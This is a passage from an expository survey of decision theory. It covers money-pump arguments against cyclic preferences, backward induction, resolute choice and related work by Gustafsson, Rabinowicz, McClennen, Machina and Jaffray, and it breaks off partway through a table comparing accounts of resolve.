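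The agent knows all along that three refusals would leave it with A, but it also knows that at stage 3 it would swap A for C instead of refusing. A single refusal therefore does not secure A, and the agent ends up one step further back in the cycle, with something it likes less.

The same reasoning extends to any number of stages. At the last stage the agent accepts the exploiter's offer, because he always offers something it prefers to what it holds. At any earlier stage, if the agent will accept at all m remaining stages whatever it does now, accepting now means it will make m + 1 trades instead of m. The extra trade moves its final holding one step along the cycle for one more payment. The agent prefers the next option even at that price, so it accepts now as well. By induction, it accepts at every stage. If each trade costs $1 and the exploiter announces thirty stages, the agent will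 go round a cycle of three options ten times and end up with its original option and $30 less.

This requires that the payments never reverse a preference, however much the agent has already paid. It does not matter whether the cycle is benign or vicious, because the agent only ever chooses between two options.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

Backward induction requires the agent to predict its behaviour at nodes it will never reach. In the persistent pump, the agent accepts the first offer partly because it predicts that, if it refused, it would choose rationally at the next two stages. But refusing would itself be irrational by the standards of backward induction. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in 1987 that an agent who has just acted irrationally may have reason to doubt that it will act rationally from then on.

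Gustafsson gives a set of predictions that would prevent the money pump. Suppose the agent predicts that if it accepted the first offer, it would then refuse the other two, against its own preferences, and end with C. It also predicts that if it refused the first offer, it would accept the next two and end with B. It prefers B to C, so it rationally refuses the first offer, ends with B and pays nothing. Accepting the first offer would be a mistake, and the agent predicts irrational choices only after that mistake, so its predictions are consistent with the idea that a rational agent stays rational until it makes a mistake.

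A defender of the pump could exclude such predictions only by holding that a rational agent must trust its own rationality even after it has acted irrationally. Rabinowicz suggested that in a short series, an agent with a firm belief in its own rationality could dismiss a past error as an isolated mistake. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this covers only agents whose belief is firm, since one mistake might be enough to shake a less confident agent. An agent that had refused twice might reasonably think that two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence, and that it probably has some tendency to choose badly.

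Dougherty therefore designs a pump that does not use backward induction. In a slightly simplified version, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It can trade a unit of A for a unit of C, a unit of C for a unit of B, and a unit of B for a unit of A at a small charge. The exploiter makes all three offers whatever the agent does. The agent prefers to accept each offer, whatever it does about the other two, because accepting always replaces a unit with one it likes better. If it accepts all three, it again has one unit of each, but less money.

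This works for ice cream, Dougherty's example, provided the agent ranks the flavours the same way however many tubs it has. It does not work for professorships, since nobody can hold three and trade one away. It also requires that accepting one offer not affect how the agent responds to the others. If refusing the first offer would make the agent refuse the rest, it could keep everything it started with by refusing that one. Dougherty thinks it enough to assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it chooses solely on the basis of them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, disagree, because an earlier choice might make the agent less rational later. An irrational agent could even turn down a trade because it prefers to make the trade.

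### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz keep backward induction but change the decision tree so that the agent needs less trust in its own later rationality. The agent again starts with A, and the exploiter offers to swap it for A−, then B, then C. The series ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer, and if it refuses all three, it keeps A.

| Node | The exploiter offers | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
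|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | it ends with A− | it goes on to node 2, still holding A |
| 2 | B | it ends with B | it goes on to node 3, still holding A |
| 3 | C | it ends with C | it ends with A |

The first offer is to swap A for A−, which is A minus some money. At node 3, the agent would swap A for C, because it prefers C. At node 2 it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So at node 1 it can have either A− or B. It prefers A−, so it accepts the first offer and pays for what it could have kept for free.

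Less far-sighted agents do better in this tree. A myopic agent compares each offer in turn with A. It refuses A− and B, then accepts C, and so ends with C without paying anything. A naive agent that follows the uncovered-choice rule also refuses A− and ends with either B or C. Foresight causes the loss here, whereas in the Standard Money Pump it prevented a loss that myopia would have caused.

Rabinowicz described a similar decision tree in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001). The agent starts with A and could end up with A plus some extra money by accepting three trades in a row, but backward induction leads it to refuse the first. It misses out on the extra money, but nobody takes anything from it. Rabinowicz concluded at the time that exploiting the agent would require the more contentious kind of backward induction. The Upfront Money Pump, which replaces the benefit at the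 end of the series with a charge at the beginning, shows that he was mistaken.

Longer cycles are no harder to exploit. If the agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, which it prefers to X₁, the exploiter first offers X₁ at a small charge, then X₂, X₃ and the rest in order.

### Why the agent must accept the first offer

In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction prescribes ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such decision problems BI-terminating, and they can defend the prescribed choices in these problems with a weaker assumption about trust. They assume only that the agent stays rational at nodes it can reach without having chosen irrationally, and that at those nodes it trusts itself to choose rationally at any other such node. They don't need to assume anything about what it would do after an irrational choice.

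The defence is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the agent could refuse at both node 1 and node 2 without acting irrationally. It would then still be rational at node 3, where it would take C, and it would foresee this at node 2. Refusing at node 2 would therefore mean giving up B for C, although it prefers B. That refusal would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition, so at least one of the two refusals is irrational.

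Now suppose that refusing at node 1 is not irrational. Then refusing at node 2 must be irrational. The agent would still be rational when it arrived at node 2, so it would accept B there, and it would foresee this at node 1. Refusing at node 1 would therefore mean giving up A− for B, although the agent prefers A−. That would be irrational, which contradicts the new supposition, so refusing at node 1 is irrational.

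Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that although refusing is irrational, accepting need not be, so the agent may still have a rational move. If the agent expects that it would take B after refusing, it has an obvious reason to accept A−, and this expectation is consistent with everything in the proof.

The proof does not carry over to the persistent pump. If it is rational to refuse the first offer in that pump, the agent will end with B. To derive a contradiction, one would have to show that accepting leads to A−. But the agent faces further choices after accepting, and if accepting is irrational, the agent may choose badly later and end with C, as in Gustafsson's example. In the Upfront Money Pump, accepting the first offer gives the agent A− immediately, so there is no later behaviour to predict.

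### Raising the payment above a million dollars

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show how to make the payment as large as one likes. They assume that whenever the agent prefers X to Y in the cycle, it still prefers X if X costs one cent more than Y, however much the two cost. The exploiter then prepares a very long series of offers, which ends as soon as the agent accepts one. The table starts at the end of the series because the reasoning begins there.

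| Offer | If the agent accepts, it has | If it refuses, it will end with |
|---|---|---|
| last | C, minus $0.01 | A |
| one before the last | B, minus $0.02 | C, minus $0.01 |
| two before the last | A, minus $0.03 | B, minus $0.02 |
| … | … | … |
| first | A, minus $1,000,000.02 | B, minus $1,000,000.01 |

At every offer the agent compares two neighbouring options in its cycle, and the one it prefers costs a cent more, which it would always pay. So it accepts the first offer and gives up $1,000,000.02 to keep A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing all 100,000,002 offers. The tree is BI-terminating, so the same weak assumption about trust is enough.

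Few people could satisfy the assumption about preferences. Someone choosing between two jobs may well pay a cent more for the better title when the jobs are free, but she is unlikely to have the same preferences if each job cost her a million dollars. But the argument against cyclic preferences does not depend on the large sum. Gustafsson cites Burros's complaint that money pumps may cause only negligible losses, and Schick's reply that any payment for what the agent could have kept for free is enough.

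### Ahmed's self-regulation

The philosopher Arif Ahmed tries to combine cyclic preferences with foresight. In the abstract of *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2017), he proposes a general approach to sequential choice that makes cyclic preferences immune to the new pumps.

Gustafsson explains the approach, called self-regulation. The agent first considers which outcomes it would choose if it could pick directly from the outcomes of all its available plans. It then avoids, if it can, any move after which its permissible choices might lead to an outcome it would not have picked. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent would not pick A− from A, A−, B and C, at least under the uncovered-choice rule, so it refuses A− at node 1. It can then end only with A, B or C, none of which includes a payment.

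Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to this agent too. If the agent continues to choose rationally, refusing A− will get it B, which it likes less. It still refuses A− because it would not have picked A− directly, since A is better, even though it knows that it will not end up with A.

Ahmed has two answers, both of which Gustafsson reports and rejects. One is that even if the proof shows a self-regulating agent to be irrational, nobody has exploited it. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he is asking whether rationality permits cyclic preferences. But the answer does weaken the money-pump argument in an important way, because the loss was supposed to convince a person with cyclic preferences that something was wrong with them. A self-regulating agent loses nothing in this tree, so the case against it depends entirely on the claim that at node 1 it should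 compare A− with B and ignore A.

Ahmed's other answer challenges that claim. He suggests that an agent should predict its later choices and then, among the results it can now bring about, choose one that it would have chosen from the results of all available plans. In the Upfront Money Pump, B passes this test but A− does not. Gustafsson objects that this is basically self-regulation again and so assumes the point in dispute. That seems right, but the opposite rule, that only A− and B matter at node 1, is equally in dispute. Ahmed can also point out that his rule agrees with backward induction for agents whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory, as Gustafsson acknowledges.

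Another way to answer Ahmed is to find a pump that works against self-regulation. In John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump, the agent first chooses among three pairs: A− and B, B− and C, and C− and A. In each pair the agent prefers the soured option, so it always pays for something it could have had for free. But an agent that starts with A may end with B− or C−, and the exploiter may have to hand over something valuable to get his payment. Gustafsson therefore doubts that the agent is exploited in this case.

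He builds a different pump out of gambles. Let A−−, B−− and C−− be A, B and C, each with two small charges, and suppose that even two charges do not reverse any preference in the cycle. The agent starts with a gamble, G, that has three equally likely results.

| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | B | C |
| G with one charge | A− | B− | C− |
| the later swaps | C−− | A−− | B−− |

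Before the draw, the exploiter offers to exchange the agent's G for G with one charge, and accepting ends the series. If the agent refuses, the exploiter waits for the result and then offers the swap listed under it. The agent would accept any of these swaps, because it prefers C−− to A, A−− to B, and B−− to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with equal chances of A−−, B−− and C−−. Accepting would give it equal chances of A−, B− and C−, which looks clearly better, so it pays to exchange G for a worse version of G.

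Self-regulation does not prevent this, because it forbids only what the agent can avoid. The agent can now bring about only two gambles, and it would have picked neither if it could have had G itself, so it has no acceptable move.

A defender of cyclic preferences could still question how this agent compares gambles. The later swaps are worse than G if the agent compares overall chances, because they offer the same three things with two charges added. But they are better if it compares the gambles one result at a time, because it prefers the swap whatever the draw. Gustafsson notes that the two methods contradict each other for these preferences, and he uses overall chances in his pump. An agent that compared gambles only result by result would rank the swaps above G, and his explanation of why it pays would no longer apply.

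### Does exploitability show irrationality?

Gustafsson needs two more principles to conclude from the loss that the preferences are irrational. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free by walking away from an exploiter. The second is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation. He reasons that a person's rationality should not depend on luck, so it does not matter that few people will ever meet an exploiter of this kind.

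One objection is that the agent in the Upfront Money Pump makes the best choice it can at node 1. It can secure A− but not A, because it cannot make its later self turn down C. Gustafsson agrees that the choice seems rational given the agent's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves because they prevent the agent from securing A.

Rabinowicz denies that the loss alone makes the preferences irrational. He argues that judging an attitude requires considering whether the agent has good grounds for it as well as the consequences of having it. A tenant who compares flats on several criteria may have good grounds for each of her preferences, and the prospect of losing money to an exploiter does not remove those grounds.

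To support this, he considers a person who fears that someone will brainwash her tonight and make her too sceptical about some claim H. She thinks there is a 1/5 chance that tomorrow she will give H a probability of 1/2. Her probability today for H, given that this happens, is 3/4. She thereby violates a principle called Reflection, which requires her probability for H, given that she will later assign it probability k, to be k. But it would be odd to call her irrational, since she has good reason to distrust what she will believe tomorrow.

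A bookmaker can nevertheless guarantee that she loses money. Today he offers her a bet on E and a bet on H that he will refund if E does not happen. If E does happen, tomorrow he will offer to buy back the bet on H for less than she paid. Each deal is fair by her probabilities at the time.

| Deal | Her result if E does not happen | Her result if E happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on E: costs 1, pays 5 | −1 | +4 |
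| Bet on H: costs 15, pays 20 | 0 | −15, and +20 if H is true |
| Selling back the bet on H for 10 | no sale | +10, and −20 if H is true |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

She might foresee this and refuse today's bets. But suppose that, like the persistent exploiter in Rabinowicz's pump, the bookmaker will offer tomorrow's deal if E happens, whether or not she bets today. If she has no bet to sell back, the deal will give her 10 up front and require her to pay 20 if H is true. It will look fair to her then, so she will take it, although by today's probabilities it costs her 5 on average. Refusing today's bets will not prevent this, so if the bookmaker adds a tiny reward for each bet, she will use backward induction and take them, knowingly accepting a certain loss.

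Rabinowicz argues that if her distrust of her future beliefs can be rational even though it leaves her open to exploitation, then exploitability alone does not prove irrationality, and cyclic preferences may also be rational. He admits that one can resist the analogy, because the person in this example expects her judgment to get worse overnight, while a sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences expects its preferences to stay the same.

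He therefore adds a case in which nobody's judgment gets worse. A wife and husband share their possessions, but each can trade without the other's consent. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. The couple start with A. An exploiter can trade the wife C for A, then the husband B for C, then the wife A for B, charging a little each time. The couple end up with A again and less money, although neither of them has cyclic preferences and each trade makes sense for the person who makes it. Rabinowicz thinks that one person's decisions at different times are not essentially different from such a couple's decisions.

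Gustafsson's answer to a similar defence by Brian Hedden also applies here. Hedden compares the agent at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does what is best for himself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson points out that those players want different things. An agent in a money pump has the same preferences at every node and knows what it has already done, so one would expect it to be able to coordinate with itself. If it fails because its preferences form a cycle, he takes the failure as evidence against those preferences.

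The two philosophers left this disagreement out of their joint paper, where they say that the question of irrationality would need a paper of its own. The agent in Sobel's *Money Pumps* (2001) is a man called George, whose cyclic preferences Sobel thinks can be reasonable. Backward induction protects George from the standard pump but lets Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter ruin him. He would be safe if he could resolve on a plan and carry it out, but Sobel considers his inability to do this a misfortune and not a fault.

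## Resolute choice: adopting a plan and keeping to it

If Sobel's George could settle on a plan and carry it out, Rabinowicz's persistent exploiter would get nothing from him. The theory of resolute choice describes an agent that can do this. McClennen (1990) developed it in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, and Rabinowicz restates it as a procedure. The agent lists the outcomes of all the plans available at the start, picks an outcome worth choosing from the whole list, and adopts a plan that leads to it. It then makes each choice the plan prescribes. Unlike a naive agent, it doesn't reconsider at every node. It also expects to carry out whatever plan it adopts, so it doesn't have to rule out any plans in advance, as a sophisticated agent must.

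### Keeping A in the Upfront Money Pump

In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent starts with A and receives successive offers to swap it for A−, B and C. The offers end when the agent accepts one. A sophisticated agent accepts A− because it predicts that it would otherwise end up with B.

A resolute agent considers all four outcomes together. Under the uncovered-choice rule, it may aim for any of them except A−, so it can plan to keep A by refusing every offer. The first two refusals are easy, since it prefers A to both A− and B. At node 3 it prefers C to A, but it follows the plan and refuses C, so it keeps A and pays nothing.

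The rule also allows it to aim for B or C.

| Plan | What the agent does | What it turns down although it prefers it to the planned outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | refuses all three offers | C, at node 3 |
| Get B | refuses A−, accepts B | A−, at node 1 |
| Get C | refuses A− and B, accepts C | B, at node 2 |

None of these plans involves a payment, but each requires the agent to turn down something it prefers to the plan's outcome. The same policy defeats the persistent exploiter. An agent that resolves to refuse thirty offers, and does so, keeps A and the $30 that a sophisticated agent would have paid.

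According to Rabinowicz, McClennen holds that the agent can refuse C at node 3 because adopting a plan changes how it evaluates its later options. Suppose an agent in the Standard Money Pump plans to trade twice and stop at B. Before it starts, it would choose A− over B. After the two trades, it judges B to be the better choice because B is what it set out to get. Its preferences between pairs of options therefore change as it moves through the tree.

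Rabinowicz rejects the possible objection that resolute choice changes the problem, because the decision tree may need an extra move at the first node to show the agent choosing a whole course of action. A resolute agent still has to decide at each node to carry out its plan, and it can still accept C at node 3. The tree would be different if the agent had locked itself into refusing.

Rabinowicz also applies the procedure to the person who fears being brainwashed overnight. If she judges her plans by today's probabilities, the best plan is to take the bookmaker's bets today and refuse his deal tomorrow, although the deal will look fair to her by then.

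### Why the cycle has to be benign

The procedure works only if at least one outcome on the full list is worth choosing. A benign cycle meets this requirement by definition. The tenant choosing among three flats may regard any of them as a sensible choice, so she can pick one and stick to it.

In a vicious cycle, the resolute agent has no outcome worth aiming for, so it has no plan to keep. Rabinowicz calls this a genuine quandary. Mr. S. faces it if Davidson and his co-authors are right that a rational agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences can still choose in the Upfront Money Pump, because it only has to compare two options at a time, though it ends up paying for A.

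McClennen avoids the problem by assuming that every set of options contains at least one worth choosing. This makes every cycle benign. The assumption is plausible for the flats, but it will not persuade someone who objects to cyclic preferences because they leave a person with no acceptable choice.

The agent also needs a rule that excludes A−, because resoluteness only ensures that the agent gets what it planned for. Rabinowicz thinks it is safe to assume that paying to return to one's starting point is never worth choosing when one could stay there for free. But a resolute agent that followed Schwartz's earlier rule, which permits A−, could adopt a plan to pay for A and carry it out.

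### Cooperation with a later self

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) begins his case for resolute choice with what "choosing by consequences" requires. He considers a decision tree with the same structure as Hammond's drug example, in which the agent's preference between the two remaining outcomes reverses before it makes its second choice.

The agent's earlier and later preferences both concern consequences, and they conflict, so caring only about consequences does not settle what the agent should do at the second choice. Concluding that only the later preference counts also requires assuming separability. McClennen rejects separability while keeping the concern with consequences.

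McClennen calls an agent that accepts separability an incremental reasoner. It may look decades ahead, but it reconsiders its plan at every step, even when it has learned nothing new. He argues that such an agent can only predict what its later self will do and adjust to that, much as it would to another person's behaviour, so it cannot really coordinate with its later self.

One way to adjust is to pay for a restriction. McClennen's agent could pay someone to make the second choice according to written instructions that the agent cannot revoke. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, gives everyday examples. People pay a subscription to a slimming club, or throw out all their wine and acquire a reputation for being poor hosts. She treats these losses as a subtler money pump, since a person with enough resolve could have had the same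 result without them.

McClennen makes a parallel argument about societies. A community can enforce its rules by watching people and punishing them, but this takes resources, reduces people's privacy and freedom, and never secures full compliance. People who keep the rules voluntarily avoid these drawbacks. He borrows John Rawls's distinction between a maxim, which summarises what has usually worked, and the rule of a practice, which participants may not set aside just because they see an advantage in doing so. A resolute agent treats its plan like the rule of a practice.

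The theory does not cover every failure of will. McClennen distinguishes two readings of the story of Odysseus. On one, the Sirens' song overpowers him, and having himself tied up is a sensible precaution. On the other, he can still think clearly but will reconsider his plan when he hears the song. McClennen's argument applies only to the second, and he groups physically addictive drugs with the first. Hammond's potential addict, who will be hooked once he starts, is therefore a poor example of someone resolute choice could help.

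McClennen also has to explain why the later self should cooperate. In Etchart-Vincent's account of McClennen's book, resolute choice is feasible when both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit from it. That gives them enough in common to cooperate, and McClennen does not need to assume a single, unchanging self behind them. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, suggests that cooperation should be easier between selves than between strangers, because successive selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

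In the Upfront Money Pump, both selves do benefit. At node 3 the agent prefers C to A. But if it were disposed to take C, it would have foreseen this and accepted A− at node 1, so it would never have reached node 3. The choice between dispositions is therefore a choice between A and A−, and the agent prefers A to A− at every node.

### The two-stage Allais problem

McClennen's main target is the independence axiom, so his standard example involves chance and an agent with a proper ordering. It uses a pair of choices that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. The agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. Each gamble pays nothing if the agent loses.

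Many people find both preferences natural. In the first choice, the gamble replaces certainty with a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, the agent will probably get nothing anyway, so an extra percentage point hardly seems to matter.

Expected utility theory does not allow this combination. Let u be the agent's utility function, with u($0) = 0. The first preference requires

u($2,400) > (33/34) × u($2,500).

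Multiplying both sides by 34/100 gives

0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500),

which is the opposite of the second preference.

Lotito works through McClennen's tree for these preferences. At the first node the agent can enter a draw or take a fixed lottery. The draw has a 66 percent chance of paying nothing and a 34 percent chance of leading to a second choice, between $2,400 for certain and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. Since 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33, entering the draw planning to gamble gives a 33 percent chance of $2,500, while entering it planning to take the cash gives a 34 percent chance of $2,400.

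The fixed lottery pays $2,401 with a probability of 34 percent and $1 otherwise. Whatever happens, it pays a dollar more than the plan to take the cash. At the start, the agent ranks the plan to gamble first, the fixed lottery second, and the plan to take the cash last.

| Agent | At the first node | If it wins the draw | What its policy gives it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | enters, planning to gamble | takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
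| Sophisticated | takes the fixed lottery | (does not enter) | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | enters, planning to gamble | gambles | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

The naive agent, which Lotito calls myopic, ends up with the prospect it liked least. After it wins the draw, it compares the cash with the gamble, ignoring what came before, and takes the cash. The fixed lottery would have given it a dollar more on either result.

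The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the cash, so it rules out the plan to gamble and takes the fixed lottery, its second choice. The resolute agent gets the prospect that all three agents liked best at the start.

Now suppose that before the draw a clerk offers, for a small fee, to remove the $2,400 option from the second choice. Without that option, the sophisticated agent would have to gamble if it won the draw, so it would have a 33 percent chance of $2,500, less the fee. It prefers this to the fixed lottery if the fee is small enough, so it will want to accept. It would then be paying to remove an option so that it can carry out a plan that was already open to it. The resolute agent carries out the same plan without paying.

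The sophisticated agent would also pay not to learn too soon that it had won. If it had to commit before the draw, it would choose the gamble, but if it hears the result first, it will take the cash. Jaffray treats a willingness to pay to avoid information as a defect, because an agent that receives information early is always free to ignore it. A resolute agent can ignore the early result and keep to its plan to gamble.

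On average, the resolute agent makes $825, the sophisticated agent $817 and the naive agent $816. These figures should not carry much weight, because the agent does not rank prospects by their average payoff. In a direct choice, it takes $2,400 in cash over a gamble worth about $2,426 on average. The case for resolve is that the resolute agent gets the prospect it likes best.

McClennen's condition that both selves benefit is harder to satisfy here than in the Upfront Money Pump, because only the agent at the first node gains from its resolve. If the draw goes well, the resolute agent faces a gamble, whereas the fixed lottery would have given it $2,401 for certain. If the draw goes badly, it has nothing, whereas the fixed lottery would have given it $1. Judging by its preferences in a direct choice, in both cases the agent would rather have taken the fixed lottery once it knows the result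 of the draw.

The comparison changes if the clerk is available. A sophisticated agent who pays him will face the same gamble after winning, but with less money. The resolute agent is better off than this one both before and after the draw. McClennen's point about saving the cost of binding oneself is therefore convincing when the alternative is to buy a restriction. It is less convincing when the agent could settle for something else, which raises the question of whether it is rational to keep a plan one would now rather drop.

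### Machina and risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina also defends agents that violate independence, but he starts from their attitude to risk. His view is easiest to understand as a reply to a 1968 argument by Howard Raiffa, which Lotito retells. An agent will draw a ball from an urn containing 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the ball is orange, the agent gets some prize Q. If it is white, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 the agent announces what it will choose if the ball is white. At 9:00 it draws a white ball, and at 9:05 it chooses.

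Raiffa asks whether the choice after a white ball should depend on Q, and whether the choice announced at 8:55 should differ from the one made at 9:05. He answers no to both, and an agent that agrees must satisfy independence. But people with the preferences Allais described want the certain $1 million when Q is also $1 million, and the gamble when Q is nothing.

Machina's (1989) *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* allows the choice to depend on Q. By 9:05 the agent no longer faces the risk of drawing an orange ball, but it has already borne that risk. Lotito quotes Machina as saying that the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", so it can still matter to the choice. An agent with this view can announce a choice at 8:55 and still prefer it at 9:05.

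Machina builds this into the way the agent evaluates its options. In McClennen's tree, an agent that wins the draw does not compare $2,400 with a 33/34 chance of $2,500 by themselves. It puts each back into the lottery it came from:

- a 34 percent chance of $2,400, with a 66 percent risk of nothing that it has already borne
- a 34 percent chance of the gamble, with the same 66 percent risk already borne

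The agent compares the same prospects as it did at the start, and in the same way. It preferred the plan to gamble, so it still prefers to gamble.

Etchart-Vincent retells Machina's best-known example, about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. The mother doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one. The independence axiom implies that a toss between two equally good results is as good as either result, so her preference violates it. She tosses the coin, and Abigail wins.

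Benjamin asks for another toss. His mother prefers a toss to simply giving the treat to Abigail, and those are the options she now has. If she considered only what lay ahead, she would have to agree, and she would have the same reason to toss again after every later result, so nobody would ever get the treat. Instead, she tells Benjamin that he has had his chance. For her, giving Abigail the treat after Benjamin has had an equal chance and lost is different from giving it to her without a toss.

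The mother's refusal seems perfectly sensible, but it may not show that rational choice can depend on the past. Hammond would count the fair toss as part of the outcome, so that "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat without one" are different consequences. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson revisit the dispute about dynamic inconsistency over such preferences, and note that most of it has concerned aversion to risk and to unknown odds. The mother's case gives only limited support to someone who dislikes risk. Benjamin's lost chance matters because he had a claim to the treat, but it is less obvious why a person who has just won a draw should care that she might have lost it.

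*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) distinguishes an agent that values a prospect in its own right from one that values it only for the outcomes it may lead to. If the agent values the prospect itself, the paper argues, worse outcomes alone don't show that its choices in a decision tree are irrational.

Lotito considers Machina's approach substantially equivalent to McClennen's, since agents in both carry out the plan they liked best at the start. Etchart-Vincent points out that the two differ psychologically. Machina's agent, such as the mother who has already tossed the coin, still prefers the planned option when the time comes and so needs no willpower to stick to it.

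The two accounts also seem to differ when an agent has made no plan. Suppose it entered the draw without thinking about what it would do if it won. Machina's agent would still gamble, because it has borne the 66 percent risk. McClennen's agent would have no resolution to keep, so it would presumably take the $2,400, as it would in a direct choice.

Machina's and McClennen's accounts also differ in the Upfront Money Pump. That tree has no chance events, so when the agent reaches node 3, it has turned down two offers but borne no risk. It therefore has no reason to refuse C on Machina's account, but it does on McClennen's, because it planned to keep A.

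### Computing a resolute plan

In the two-stage Allais problem, the sophisticated agent gets something it likes less, but it doesn't lose money for certain. Jaffray shows that it can do worse when some probabilities are unknown. His example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. To put figures on the example, suppose the agent dislikes unknown odds, so it values a $100 bet on red at $33.33 but the same bet on black alone or on yellow alone at only $20.

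The agent can accept a combined bet now, or toss a fair coin and then choose a bet.

| Choice | What it pays | Value to the agent when it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Combined bet, before the toss | $1, plus $100 on heads and black or on tails and yellow | $34.33 |
| After heads: red | $100 on red | $33.33 |
| After heads: black | $2, plus $100 on black | $22 |
| After tails: red | $100 on red | $33.33 |
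| After tails: yellow | $2, plus $100 on yellow | $22 |

The combined bet has a known 1/3 chance of winning the $100. The coin gives black and yellow half the weight each, so the chance is half of 2/3 whatever their mix.

A sophisticated agent predicts that it would bet on red after either toss, so tossing the coin is worth $33.33 to it. It accepts the combined bet instead, which is worth $34.33. But it could have tossed the coin, bet on black after heads and bet on yellow after tails. This plan wins the $100 in exactly the same cases as the combined bet and pays $2 on top instead of $1, so the agent has given up a dollar whatever happens.

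Jaffray calls a plan dominated if another available plan pays at least as much in every case and more in some. A resolute agent avoids the dominated bet by following the plan it values most at the start, which is worth $35.33. So it bets on black after heads, although it would prefer red without the plan.

A resolute agent's choice after heads depends on parts of the tree that it can no longer reach. Suppose the alternative to red after tails were black instead of yellow, and the combined bet paid nothing. Planning to bet on black whichever way the coin landed would no longer balance the unknown proportions, so the best plan would be to bet on red either way. The agent would then choose red after heads, even though its two options there are the same as before.

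A resolute agent cannot use backward induction, which solves each part of the tree separately. It could instead compare all plans at the start, but there may be far too many. If a chance event can lead to any of twenty nodes, each with two options, there are over a million plans. Jaffray also doubts that later selves would accept what he calls the dictatorship of the initial self.

He therefore looks for less demanding forms of cooperation that a computer can work out. In the simplest, justifiable choice, each self promises only that every move it makes will belong to at least one undominated plan. The agent removes all other moves from the tree and then uses backward induction on what is left, as a sophisticated agent would.

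Finding every undominated plan is difficult, so in practice the procedure finds only some of them. It gives each possible event a positive weight, treats the weights as probabilities, and looks for the plan with the highest weighted average payoff. No plan can dominate this one, because a dominating plan would have a higher average. Ordinary backward induction can find it, since weighted averages satisfy independence. Repeating the calculation with other weights produces more undominated plans, and together they form the reduced tree.

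Justifiable choice protects the agent from money pumps. Jaffray uses "money pump" for cases in which an agent pays a fee and ends up back in an earlier position. If the agent had refused, it would have had the same opportunities and kept the fee, so every plan that includes paying is dominated. For the same reason, the agent won't pay to avoid information.

Jaffray does not discuss cyclic preferences, but his promise would also help in the Upfront Money Pump. Accepting A− is clearly dominated by keeping A, so the agent removes that move. Backward induction on the remaining tree then leads it to B without a payment. Ahmed's proposal leads to the same result. McClennen's agent could also have kept A.

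In the urn example, justifiable choice removes the combined bet. The agent then tosses the coin and bets on red whatever the result. No available plan dominates this one, but at the start the agent values it at $33.33, less than either the combined bet or the best plan. Avoiding dominated plans is therefore a weaker aim than McClennen's.

Justifiable choice does not always achieve this aim. Each move may belong to some undominated plan, but moves after different events may come from different plans, and their combination can be dominated. Jaffray constructs a tree in which this happens.

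His stronger procedure keeps track of whole plans. It works back from the end of the reduced tree. Each self provisionally picks the continuation it likes best, and the procedure records which undominated plan that continuation came from. One step earlier, the agent considers only the recorded plans, each as a whole, and picks the one it now likes best. Since the procedure never mixes parts of different plans, the plan it reaches at the start is undominated. That plan also takes account of what the later selves wanted, and may differ from the one the first self would have chosen alone.

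Even this could require a later self to accept something it likes much less than an available alternative. Jaffray therefore adds a limit, ε₀. Each self accepts a continuation only if its value is no more than ε₀ below that of the best continuation the self knows it can enforce. This requires all the selves to measure value on the same scale.

In the urn example, betting on black after heads is worth $11.33 less to the later self than betting on red. A later self with a limit of $12 would accept that loss, but one with a limit of $5 would refuse, making the plan to bet on black and then yellow unavailable. Any self can rule out a plan by rejecting its part in it. If every undominated plan the procedure has found is ruled out, cooperation at that limit has failed, and the agent has to find other plans or ask its later selves to accept larger losses.

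## Is it rational to keep a plan one would now rather drop?

In Jaffray's procedure, a later self may refuse its part in a plan if the sacrifice is too large. McClennen's resolute agent follows the plan, but McClennen's critics doubt that the agent has a good reason to.

In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent starts with A and plans to keep it. It turns down A−, then B, and reaches node 3, where it can swap A for C. It prefers C to A and no further offers will follow, so if it breaks its plan now, it gets something it likes better and pays nothing.

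By node 3 the agent has already benefited from its plan. It refused A− because it expected to keep A, and keeping A adds nothing to that benefit. But its expectation was correct only if it will refuse C.

### Six accounts of resolve

Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and thinks that none of them answers money-pump arguments. The accounts differ over what happens when an agent that planned to keep A can take C.

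| Account | What happens at node 3 |
|---|---|
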